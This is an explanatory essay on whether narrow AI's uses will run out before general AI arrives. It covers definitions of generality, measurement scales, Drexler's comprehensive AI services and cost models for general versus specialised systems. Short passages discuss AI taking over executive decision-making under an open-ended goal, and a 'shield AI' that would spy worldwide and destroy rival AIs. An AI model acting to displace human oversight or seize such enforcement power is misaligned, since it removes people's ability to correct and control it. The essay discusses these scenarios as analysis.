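# Will the uses of narrow AI run out before general AI arrives?

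## What "narrow", "general" and "exhausted" mean

Stockfish is a chess engine that takes a position on the board and returns a move. It beats every human player, but it can only play chess. Researchers call it narrow AI. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can also play chess, as well as write computer code and draft a contract. Researchers disagree about whether ChatGPT and its successors already count as general AI.

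Engineers have built narrow systems for chess, speech recognition and predicting the shapes of proteins. Each success leaves one fewer task for the next narrow system. A general system would do the remaining tasks without anyone building a program for each. The question is whether the useful tasks open to narrow systems will run out before a general system arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent dispute about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive to different definitions of it.

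Developers build or train a narrow system, also called a specialised system, for one task or a small family of tasks, and must rebuild or retrain it before it can do others. A general system can take on most tasks people do, with little or no rebuilding for each. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, are hard to classify as either. Developers train these general-purpose models once on broad data, then adapt or instruct them for many tasks. Whether they are general depends largely on whether writing a new instruction counts as rebuilding.

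### What makes a system narrow

The oldest test of whether an AI is narrow is whether it is confined to one domain. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, gives the example of a program that runs a data centre's cooling units efficiently but could not put together a music playlist. Rehak considers every existing AI system narrow, including large language models, and regards "general purpose" as a misleading marketing term. He argues that a language model will return something for any prompt, but only a person who knows the context can judge whether the answer is useful. This is a fair complaint about reliability but a weaker argument that the models are narrow, since a system can do many things badly without being confined to one domain.

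Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph, rejects the domain test for modern models. A language model translates, summarises and writes code. Calling it narrow because it "only does language" stretches the idea of a domain until it excludes almost nothing, and calling it general because it does many things within language gives up the distinction the test was supposed to draw.

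Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, instead distinguishes narrow from general systems by how they handle changed circumstances. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) observes that a narrow system generally needs some human reprogramming after even a small change in the context or the desired behaviour, whereas people adapt themselves. He counted the language models of 2023 as narrow, but suggested "closed-scope" as a better name because their scope is wider than any one person's and includes a large part of the tasks for which the internet contains examples. He considered that scope closed because it stops at what people knew how to do when the developers collected the training data.

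Part of Goertzel's claim can be tested. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation ARC Prize, puts models into unfamiliar environments where they must work out the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Those scores fitted the closed-scope picture very well, but in September 2026 ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6 at 95% or higher on all three of its tests. This does not refute Goertzel, because an artificial environment is much simpler than an unfamiliar job, but anyone who claims that language models cannot cope with novelty now needs different evidence.

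Kriuk keeps Goertzel's idea and turns it into a count. A system is narrow, on his definition, if a human has to produce every change in its behaviour that a new context calls for. Narrowness then comes in degrees: a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. He also proposes an "adaptivity index":

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings a person must choose to deploy the system on a task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and the system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, then α = (1 − 0.1) × 0.95, or about 0.86. A system that matched the specialist's performance with no human choices would score 1.

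Kriuk counts the choice of a prompt template as one of these settings and concludes that general-purpose models are mostly narrow, because prompting is human tuning under a new name. But the index counts a typed sentence and a month of retraining as the same unit, which is hard to accept when the question is how much work a new task takes. The underlying definition also has the odd consequence that an employee who changes course because a manager has explained the new situation is narrow on that occasion.

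The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a less strict view, a "ladder of generality" on which each step reduces the effort that a new task needs. Writing a program from scratch takes the most effort, training an existing learning method on labelled examples takes less, and typing an instruction to a general-purpose model takes less again. On this view, a model's need for prompting is relevant to whether it is narrow but doesn't prove that it is. Prompting takes little effort compared with what a new task used to require, and there may be further steps above it.

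In 2026, language models are called both narrow and general. Kriuk calls them mostly narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the leading systems "general-purpose AI", but describes their abilities as "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra meets the definition of AGI that the firm had published 13 months earlier. That definition requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which some of the people above would call narrow AI.

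The answer to the title question depends largely on whether present language models are called narrow or general. Every contract a chatbot drafts is a use of narrow AI in Kriuk's sense, so narrow uses include most of what language models do, and their number grows with each new model. Narrow AI could then spread through most office work before anything general exists. General AI in Forrester's sense arrived in 2026, so the answer is no unless the specialised uses had already run out by then. The question stays open only for those who think present models are general-purpose but not yet general.

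### Two scales for generality

Several groups have tried to replace the two labels with a measurement. The best-known is the "Levels of AGI" grid from Google DeepMind, set out in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The grid classifies systems by how well they perform compared with people and over how wide a range of tasks. Its narrow column covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and its general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

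| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none in 2023 |
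| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none in 2023 |

A general system earns a level only by reaching the threshold on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on some of them. Morris and colleagues therefore listed the leading language models of 2023 twice, as Emerging AGI (level 1) overall and as Competent Narrow AI (level 2) for some tasks, such as short essays and simple code. A chatbot can thus be classed as both general and narrow in the same grid.

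In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that language models were already AGI because they could attempt such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a model must also perform those tasks well. They argued that a model that can do mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet general enough to count as AGI.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official update on how current models rate on the grid. It also comes from Google DeepMind, and two of the grid's creators, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, co-wrote it. It uses "Competent AGI" as its definition of AGI, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to reach it. This is a judgement rather than a test result. Morris and colleagues said from the start that firm classification would need a standard set of tasks,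 which did not exist.

Judgements about whether current AI is general also go out of date quickly. *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay by Todd that was online by April 2026, listed novel research among the tasks at which models were still weaker than human experts. Genewein and colleagues withhold the label of AGI, but in the same work they cite an AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts.

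According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid's two columns make generality a yes-or-no matter. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five steps by how many kinds of task a system has mastered. One step is success across the majority of human cognitive domains. A graded scale suits language models better, but it doesn't give a clear date for the arrival of general AI, which the title question requires.

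*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

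GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Of the 30 extra points, seven came from reasoning, six each from mathematics and hearing, and four each from vision and from reading and writing. Memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, stayed at 0 out of 10. The scores for retrieval and speed did not change either.

No later model has an official score. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still uses the 2025 figures. The 57% score is for a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so it doesn't show how far AI is from AGI at the end of 2026.

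The total can also hide a critical weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to the total, yet a system that retains nothing from one session to the next is hardly generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a problem closer to Kriuk's. The definition leaves open whether performance in response to a prompt is enough, and it measures coverage of ten domains rather than whether ability carries over to new conditions.

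Google DeepMind has since moved towards a profile of separate scores instead of a total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. It proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school on each one. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty would be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. The profile deals with Reynolds's objection, since speed can no longer make up for missing memory. So far, the published profiles are of hypothetical systems, because Burnell and colleagues consider existing tests too patchy, and too likely to leak into training data, to rate real ones.

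### When uses run out

"Exhausted" is just as ambiguous and has had far less attention. It can mean that there are no new tasks left for the technology to take on, that buyers see no further uses worth buying, or that researchers have nothing worthwhile left to discover.

Technical exhaustion means that for every task that can be treated separately, a specialised system already matches the best humans. Chess meets that standard, with Stockfish at the top of the grid's narrow column. All the other separate tasks would have to meet it too, which is roughly the full range of what the engineer Eric Drexler calls AI services, systems that each deliver a bounded result with bounded time and resources. The definition depends heavily on which tasks count as separate. Drafting a contract looks like a separate task, but it becomes tied to the negotiation if the client changes her mind halfway through.

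Economic exhaustion means that every use of specialised systems that would repay its cost is already in operation. For example, suppose a camera system that spots cracked bottles costs $40,000 a year, and would save more than that at 70 of a country's 100 bottling plants. Once those 70 have it, the use is economically exhausted, although the cameras would also work in the other 30. If the price then drops to $10,000 and the system becomes worthwhile for another 20 plants, the use is no longer exhausted. AI prices normally fall, so economic exhaustion at one year's prices may be over by the next. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would bring a $1 billion job down to about $250,000 in six years.

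Research exhaustion means that further work on specialised systems no longer yields enough knowledge or money to attract effort. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits might make two mistakes in a thousand. If halving that rate would take a team a year, and no journal would publish the improvement and no bank would pay for it, the team will work on something else. Banks might still be installing the existing program 20 years later, so the fact that researchers have left a field is poor evidence that its applications are finished.

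The Levels of AGI grid applies only to the technical sense. Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do rather than what anyone has deployed, because law, cost and custom can keep a capable system out of use for years.

All three senses also need a list of tasks, and the list can grow. Suppose specialised systems cover 80 of 100 useful tasks. If 50 new tasks appear and specialised systems take on ten of them, they now cover 90 of 150, so their share falls from 80% to 60%. The number of uncovered tasks triples, from 20 to 60. A test with a fixed set of tasks, such as the Remote Labor Index with its freelance projects, cannot measure this kind of change.

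New work has appeared on that scale before. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 63% of American workers in 2018 held jobs that did not exist in 1940. Some of those jobs must combine tasks that people already did in 1940 under other titles. But a forecaster who listed every useful task in 1940 and waited for machines to take them all over would have missed a large part of what people were doing by 2018.

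## The argument that specialised systems will cover the useful tasks first

There are two ways narrow AI could run out of uses before general AI arrives. The first is that specialised systems spread until they cover every useful task, which is roughly what Drexler describes in his work on AI services. The second is that general AI is delayed, because funding stops or people decide they can do without it, for so long that even slow progress on narrow systems is enough to cover those tasks first.

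### Whether success uses up the money

The argument about money comes from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. By December 2010 a user called Mass_Driver had posted *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* there. "Foom" is forum slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that it soon has almost unlimited power. Mass_Driver gave three reasons why this might not happen within a century: people might wipe themselves out first, computer hardware might hit a physical limit, or software might hit a limit on how efficient a program can be. A commenter added that AI research might lose its funding by succeeding. The argument, from an essay that the commenter linked to, goes like this:

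1. Funders pay for AI research because they want particular problems solved.
2. Specialised systems are gradually solving those problems.
3. The solutions do not provide a foundation for general AI.
4. So the field will run out of what the commenter called "the problems that justify funding the field", and work on general AI will end.

The commenter wondered whether this had already happened.

The worry was reasonable at the time. Years earlier, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had complained that researchers had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" and had yet to attack general intelligence, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. Minsky was talking about neglect rather than a lack of funding, but the two tend to go together because researchers mostly work on what someone will pay for.

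JoshuaZ, another LessWrong user, considered this the commenter's best argument but thought it proved less than the commenter wanted. Funding for general AI could fall a long way without reaching zero, which would delay general AI rather than prevent it. If progress were proportional to spending, for example, a 90% cut would turn a 20-year project into a 200-year one. This is a good reply to the claim that general AI will never come, but it doesn't settle whether general AI will arrive before the uses of narrow AI run out, because narrow systems could take over a great many tasks in 200 years.

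Another reader doubted that the problems would run out. As AI solves more of them, people find more uses for it, including some they could not see until AI reached a certain level. Few people asked for live captions on every video call until speech recognition was good enough to produce them. If that is typical, the list of problems grows while researchers work through it, as the list of jobs did after 1940.

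The claim that funding would run out has since been fairly tested. OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and in January 2021 Mind Matters (2021) still called it an open question whether the company could attract that much. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round. Investors were funding general-purpose models on this scale while many narrow problems, such as driving a car safely in any city, were still unsolved.

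The commenter wrongly treated the money for particular problems and the money for general AI as separate. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* describes how general-purpose models turned AI from an application into a technology that users can configure for specific purposes. A law firm that wants contracts drafted and a hospital that wants its notes summarised can now pay for the same model, so spending on problems that used to justify specialised systems now helps to fund general-purpose ones.

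The commenter was also wrong to think that narrow work laid no foundation. The commenter argued that in machine learning, the researchers learn how to build better systems while the computer learns only its own domain. JoshuaZ replied that Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s, could modify its own rules of thumb, but another user pointed out that it did so only within a very limited domain. A better counterexample is the transformer, which came after the discussion. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017 to improve machine translation, but it turned out to work for a great many other tasks, and today's language models are built on it.

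Disappointing returns could still make investors lose patience with the companies that train these models, which would delay general AI. But that is nearly the opposite of narrow AI having solved everything people would pay for.

### Covering every task with services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described a future in which developers keep adding AI services until together the services can do practically anything. He called this "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS).

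Drexler starts from the way people already organise difficult work. A chemical company can do things that no single employee could, because its chemists, accountants and engineers each know their own field. They can train at the same time, since a student of organic chemistry needs to know almost nothing about financial management. The managers who coordinate them don't need to know everything they know. Drexler expects AI to follow the same pattern, with specialised systems doing the work and other systems coordinating them. If some of these systems can also build new ones, the collection can keep growing until it covers every task, without anyone having to build one system that does everything.

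Drexler also found this division of labour inside AI systems. One translation system of the time contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all began with the same design but specialised in different features of language during training, without anyone assigning them roles. This arrangement let engineers increase the model's capacity a thousandfold. The example is good evidence that specialisation is useful. But engineers trained the experts together as parts of one network, so the example fits a large general model with specialised parts at least as well as a collection of separate services.

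A user with a task would then need a way to find the right service. Drexler suggests treating each task as a point in a space. A map gives every town two coordinates, and towns with similar coordinates are close together. Machine-learning systems already do the same with pictures, sentences and products, using lists of tens to thousands of coordinates called embeddings. For a task, the coordinates could represent whether it involves vision or language, whether the pictures show cities or deserts, what kind of output the user wants and how quickly they need it.

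Each service covers a region of this space, and Drexler calls that region a tile. A program that only reads number plates has a small tile, and one that labels everything in a street scene has a larger one. The gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet.

When a new task arrives, the system looks for the nearest service. One common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)

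Here t is the task's list of coordinates and s is the service's. The top of the fraction multiplies each task coordinate by the matching service coordinate and adds up the results. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and the bottom of the fraction adjusts for the arrows' lengths so that only their directions matter.

Suppose there are only three coordinates, and the task of finding cyclists in street photographs is at (0.8, 0.6, 0). A street-scene service at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A French translation service at (0, 0, 1) scores 0. All three arrows have length 1, so dividing by their lengths doesn't change the scores, and the photographs go to the street-scene service.

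Searches like this were already practical when Drexler was writing. He cites an algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million points in milliseconds on one processor. The Chinese company Alibaba used it to recommend products by matching billions of items and customers.

Choosing coordinates that put the right things close together is much harder. Drexler proposes training the coordinates of tasks and services jointly, so that a short distance predicts good performance. This should work well for tasks that resemble earlier ones, because there will be records of how each service did. It is less convincing for unfamiliar tasks, which lack such records. Drafting a contract for a client who keeps changing her mind might be placed very close to an ordinary contract-drafting service that can't do it.

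If a task falls into a gap, another service builds what is missing. Drexler's main candidates are metalearning systems, which learn how to train other systems. He pictures a metalearning system as a very large tile that covers many tasks. Its first use on each task is slow and takes a lot of data and computing power, because it has to train something new. He also imagines even broader services that do AI research, searching for new network designs, training methods and data. These would need still more resources, so a task would reach them only after everything quicker had failed.

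Drexler calls the whole collection general AI because it can fill its own gaps. He takes general intelligence to be the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of abilities, including engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning. A collection that can always build the next service has that capacity, even if every service in it is narrow. He thinks his account differs from the usual picture of AGI mainly in its terminology, in being more concrete, and in not assuming that general intelligence has to be a single agent. The collection would also count as general by Kriuk's test, since a human would no longer have to adapt it to each new task.

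If Drexler is right, narrow systems cannot run out of uses before general AI arrives, because a collection of narrow systems that covers every task and can extend itself would already be general AI.

Technical exhaustion can happen without general AI only if the collection of specialised services cannot extend itself. A fixed set of services might cover every task on today's list without being able to build more services, but the exhaustion would last only until somebody thought of a new task.

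Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed these ideas with Drexler over several months, agreed with him about the early stages. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) found it plausible that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. For example, AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as people do.

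But Ngo doubted that separate services could compete with a unified system in the long run, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. One of his examples was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would form that impression and pass it to another that wrote essays.

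Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities once, in one system, especially if that system can also pick up new tasks quickly. That system would not be a narrow service. He accepted that it might have specialised parts, but he objected to requiring people to specify or even understand what each part does, because systems that learn their own internal organisation tend to work better. The translation system supports his point, since nobody assigned specialities to its thousands of experts.

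Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Drexler in the discussion that followed. Ngo had argued that AGI would probably resemble human beings, the only example of general intelligence so far. Shah thought that how earlier technologies developed was better evidence than how humans evolved. He also argued that a service could know about things outside its task, and gave the example of translation, which benefits from a broad understanding of the world.

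Ngo and Shah came closest to the crux when they discussed how to combine services for a new task. Ngo thought that whatever combined them would itself need a broad understanding of the world, so a general system would still be needed. He guessed that Drexler would want to build this overseer out of bounded services too, and that the main disagreement would then be about how well that arrangement could compete. Shah agreed that this was the argument he would make.

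Ngo also sketched the future he had in mind, in which developers apply AI to every industry and automate the tasks as well defined as games, but the services never become good enough to cover everything. Meanwhile, other researchers work on general agents, which eventually overtake the services. In that future, narrow AI spreads very widely and still has uses left when general AI arrives.

In 2023 Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought the services model described the world quite well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and prompts, which makes them cheaper and more reliable. But he acknowledged that language models had significantly weakened, though not destroyed, his argument that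 a single general system would have to be more complicated than a set of services.

It makes no difference to Drexler's model whether a narrow or a general system delivers a service, but it does matter for the title question. A contract-drafting service that runs on a general-purpose model counts as one of his AI services, but it isn't a use of narrow AI unless general-purpose models count as narrow. AI services could therefore cover every task while narrow systems covered only some of them.

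### Whether people need general AI at all

In 2014 a commenter in an online reading group asked who really wants AGI. The question is sensible because people mostly value particular results, such as an accurate translation, a correct diagnosis or a safe drive home. If specialised systems could provide most of these results, a general system would add little except danger, and there would be no good reason to build one, however long the specialised systems took to develop.

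Drexler made a version of this argument in 2019, writing that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services can deliver. Four years later he still knew of no persuasive case that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable, or safer, than an equally capable group of task-focused ones. He attributed the ambition to build one to inertia, a habit of imagining AI as a person, and bragging rights, but he thought developers would probably build such agents anyway.

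Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, has turned the argument into a policy proposal. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he urges governments to prevent the development of AGI and encourage "tool AI" instead. He thinks of AGI as combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Tool AI can be very powerful, but it lacks a high level of at least one of these. He proposes legal limits on the computing power developers may use and stricter liability for the most dangerous systems.

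Tool AI in this sense can be general. A system that could answer almost any question very well but never acted on its own would be general, and it would still be a tool because it lacked autonomy. A world that followed Aguirre's advice could therefore have general AI long before specialised systems ran out of uses. Aguirre is also recommending a policy, not predicting one, so his essay is not evidence that governments will adopt it.

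The claim that specialised systems could provide most of what people want is also doubtful, because many tasks are worth too little to justify building a system for each one. Suppose a museum would pay $2,000 to have 3,000 old letters sorted by sender, but a program built for the job would cost $30,000. Nobody would build the program, but a general-purpose model might sort the letters in an afternoon for a few dollars. The museum does not want AGI, but it has good reason to buy something more general than a letter-sorting program, as do many other customers.

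The usual objection to relying on tools is competition. Ngo imagined a company in which one AI gives strategic advice that the chief executive can't improve on and another AI carries it out. The company would then have no reason to keep the chief executive. Ngo expected competitive pressure to merge narrow systems into a single one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value.

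Shah thought that people would go on making nearly all the important decisions for a long time. He compared them to a driver who almost always follows Google Maps but checks that it isn't sending the car down a closed road. Since the AI does most of the thinking, the checking need not slow things down much. Ngo replied that the AI would then be in the position of a chief executive today, with the humans as the board of directors. I think Ngo has the stronger argument, because a company may need years to find out that a strategy was bad, whereas a driver can see that a road is closed.

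Competition is also a problem because even if nearly every company were content with tools, one that wasn't could still build a general system. Shah suggested that, given enough time, people could use AI services to build global systems that kept new AGIs under control, much as governments control most people today. Ngo thought this unlikely because it would require very capable services and very good international coordination. He added that if the services had done little harm, people would probably conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong.

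Mass_Driver had proposed something similar in *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*. A "shield AI" would leave the world roughly as it was, but would find and destroy any other AI that seemed to be growing too powerful too quickly. One commenter objected that this would not be a modest tool, because it would need a worldwide spying network and a way to enforce its decisions in countries that refused to cooperate. Mass_Driver thought that three very good satellites and some decent hacking software might be enough for the spying. Whoever enforced such a limit would also have to recognise a general system, and Forrester and Google DeepMind already disagree about whether one exists.

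## The argument that one general system will overtake many specialised ones

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued that Drexler's account of AI services had missed something important about cost. He had understood Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that needed the least computing power, and that automation would therefore spread slowly through the economy. Barnett acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this.

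Training a separate model from scratch for each job made sense in 2018, when most training budgets were tiny. It is wasteful when a model needs something like 10^25 arithmetic operations of training to perform well. Developers can instead do most of the training once, on a general-purpose model, and then fine-tune it for each job with only a little extra training.

### When one general model is cheaper

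Barnett used invented figures to show how much difference this makes. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translating languages, stacking boxes or driving cars. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and the least profitable ones only once economic growth had made the money available.

Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Automating the first task still costs $1 trillion. But automating two tasks costs $1.001 trillion instead of $2 trillion, and automating 100 costs about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. Companies could go from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything soon after somebody finished the general model.

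The same comparison works with other figures. Let n be the number of tasks, C the cost of a separate system for each one, F the fixed cost of the general model and c the cost of adapting it to one task. Separate systems cost nC in total, and the general route costs F + nc. The general route is cheaper when F + nc is less than nC, which rearranges to:

n > F / (C − c)

With Barnett's figures, F/(C − c) is 999/999, or 1, so the general model is cheaper from the second task onwards. His case is extreme because the general model costs slightly less than a single narrow system. If the general model instead cost as much as 100 narrow systems (F = 100C), and each adaptation cost a tenth as much as a new system (c = 0.1C), F/(C − c) would be 100/0.9, or about 111.1. The general model would then be cheaper from 112 tasks upwards. At 112 tasks, the general model and its adaptations would cost 111.2C,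 and the separate systems would cost 112C.

The value of the tasks also affects whether anyone builds either kind of system. A company will build a narrow system only for a task worth more than C, but a general model is worth building if the combined value of its tasks exceeds F plus the cost of the adaptations. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and automating each is worth half of C. Every narrow system would lose money, so nobody would build one. On the milder figures, the general model would cost 200C (100C for the model and 0.1C for each of 1,000 adaptations), while automating all the tasks would be worth 500C.

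If Barnett is right, many tasks will probably still be undone by narrow systems when a general system arrives. Companies won't build a narrow system for a task worth less than C, even if engineers know how, which rules out technical exhaustion. Economic exhaustion is still possible, but it might take only a few systems. If only ten tasks in a thousand are worth more than C, companies could exhaust the profitable uses of narrow AI by building ten systems. The other 990 tasks would remain, and some would become profitable as soon as C fell.

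Narrow systems could also delay the general one by taking over tasks before it is built. Companies can't recover what they have already spent on narrow systems, so only the remaining tasks count towards the 112 needed to justify the general model on cost. If narrow systems already do 60 of 150 tasks, the remaining 90 are too few. This is a better version of the LessWrong commenter's worry that success would use up the money for AI research. But the argument only works if the list of tasks is short. With 10,000 tasks, narrow systems would have to take over nearly 9,900 before the general model stopped being worth building.

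### What the argument assumes

Barnett's argument depends mainly on skills transferring from one task to another, because transfer keeps c small. If adapting the general model costs 95% as much as building a new system, the break-even point in the milder case rises from 112 tasks to about 2,000. If adapting it costs just as much as building a new system, the general model never breaks even.

Barnett thought large models transferred their knowledge efficiently enough to do well at almost any task after a little extra training. This is plausible for work done in text, since a model that has learned English can apply it to contracts, medical notes and complaint letters. It is less plausible for stacking boxes, which is one of Barnett's examples. A general model might plan the stacking very well, but every warehouse would still need to buy robot arms, and somebody would have to collect data on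 what happens when a heavy box starts to slip. For physical tasks, c could be quite close to C.

The work of adapting a model to a task also includes finding the task. A reader of Barnett's essay asked who would do this. There might be ten thousand uses for AI, and an AI company would have to be massive to develop a product for each. If its customers look for the uses instead, automation can go only as fast as they find them. Automating "almost everything" might then take decades rather than happen "soon afterwards".

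The argument also slightly overstates the cost of narrow systems, because it assumes each one is built from scratch. A team that wants to detect crop diseases in photographs can reuse the programming tools and training methods of a team that detected skin cancer. If such reuse halved C and left the general model's costs unchanged, the break-even point in the milder case would rise to about 250 tasks.

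Finally, general models could develop in stages. Barnett acknowledged that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He guessed that a model that could automate almost everything people do would take 100,000 to 10 billion times as much training computation as one that could automate a few valuable tasks. He expected a sudden change at the low end of that range, but at the high end there could be many models in between, each making it affordable to automate another batch of tasks. Automation would then spread gradually, as in Barnett's reading of Drexler, but general-purpose models would do most of the automated work.

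### The cost of running a general model

Barnett accepted that a general model can be cheaper to build than a thousand narrow ones and still be more expensive to use. The model is large, and a customer who only wants translations has to pay to run all of it. He therefore expected developers to fine-tune a general model for a task and then compress it as much as they could without harming its performance. They would compress some models much more than others, because a translator could probably manage with far less computing power than an AI chief executive, which would benefit from knowing about nearly everything.

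Smaller models can be much cheaper to run. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) relies on earlier findings that the price per token (a word or part of a word) rises roughly in proportion to a model's number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. A model a tenth of the size would therefore cost about a tenth as much per token. This applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A model that passes each token to only a few of its experts, like the translation system Drexler described, avoids some of the cost.

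Whether the saving justifies a separate system depends on how often the customer will use it. Once the general model exists, a narrow system is worth building when the number of uses exceeds:

(C − c) / (g − s)

Here g is the cost per use of the general model and s is the cost per use of the narrow one. Suppose an insurance company wants to sort its letters. A narrow system costs $30,000 to build, plus 0.1 cents per letter. Adapting a general model costs $3,000, plus 1 cent per letter. The narrow system saves 0.9 cents per letter, so it takes 3 million letters to recover the extra $27,000. A national postal service could handle that many in a day, but a small insurer might never reach that number.

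*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for the AI Worldview Prize run by the philanthropic Future Fund, makes a much bolder case for narrow systems. It predicts that 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform a single AGI at a real business or military objective, given equal training data, computing power and memory. It argues that the AGI would take longer to train, need more checks on its behaviour and respond more slowly, because each request would have to pass through an enormous network. It also points out that evolution has produced many specialised animals but only one species with general intelligence.

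The condition of equal computing power favours the AGI. If the 1,000 networks share the same computing power as the AGI, each gets a thousandth of it on average. Every network that needs to understand English has to learn it using its own share, while the AGI has to learn it only once. Betting on the networks is therefore most attractive when the tasks have little in common, such as steering a drone and predicting the demand for cement. It is least attractive for office work, where most tasks need many of the same abilities.

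The entrant also bets that people will prove they can build AGI and then not bother with it, because narrow systems will do almost everything people are comfortable letting AI do. Even if that is correct, general AI would arrive while narrow systems still had uses.

Running costs have also been falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, measures the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, scoring 75% with OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same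 score for $0.0004 a question.

Prices fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). The decline also slows over time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* lists other researchers' estimates, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the test and the level of performance, so 13-fold is only a rough estimate.

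As running costs fall, a narrow system becomes harder to justify, even if its own costs fall just as quickly. Suppose both prices in the insurance example fall 13-fold. The purpose-built system is still ten times cheaper per letter, but it now saves only 0.07 cents on each one, so it has to handle 39 million letters to pay for itself instead of 3 million. If only the general model's price falls, it becomes cheaper per letter than the purpose-built system within the year.

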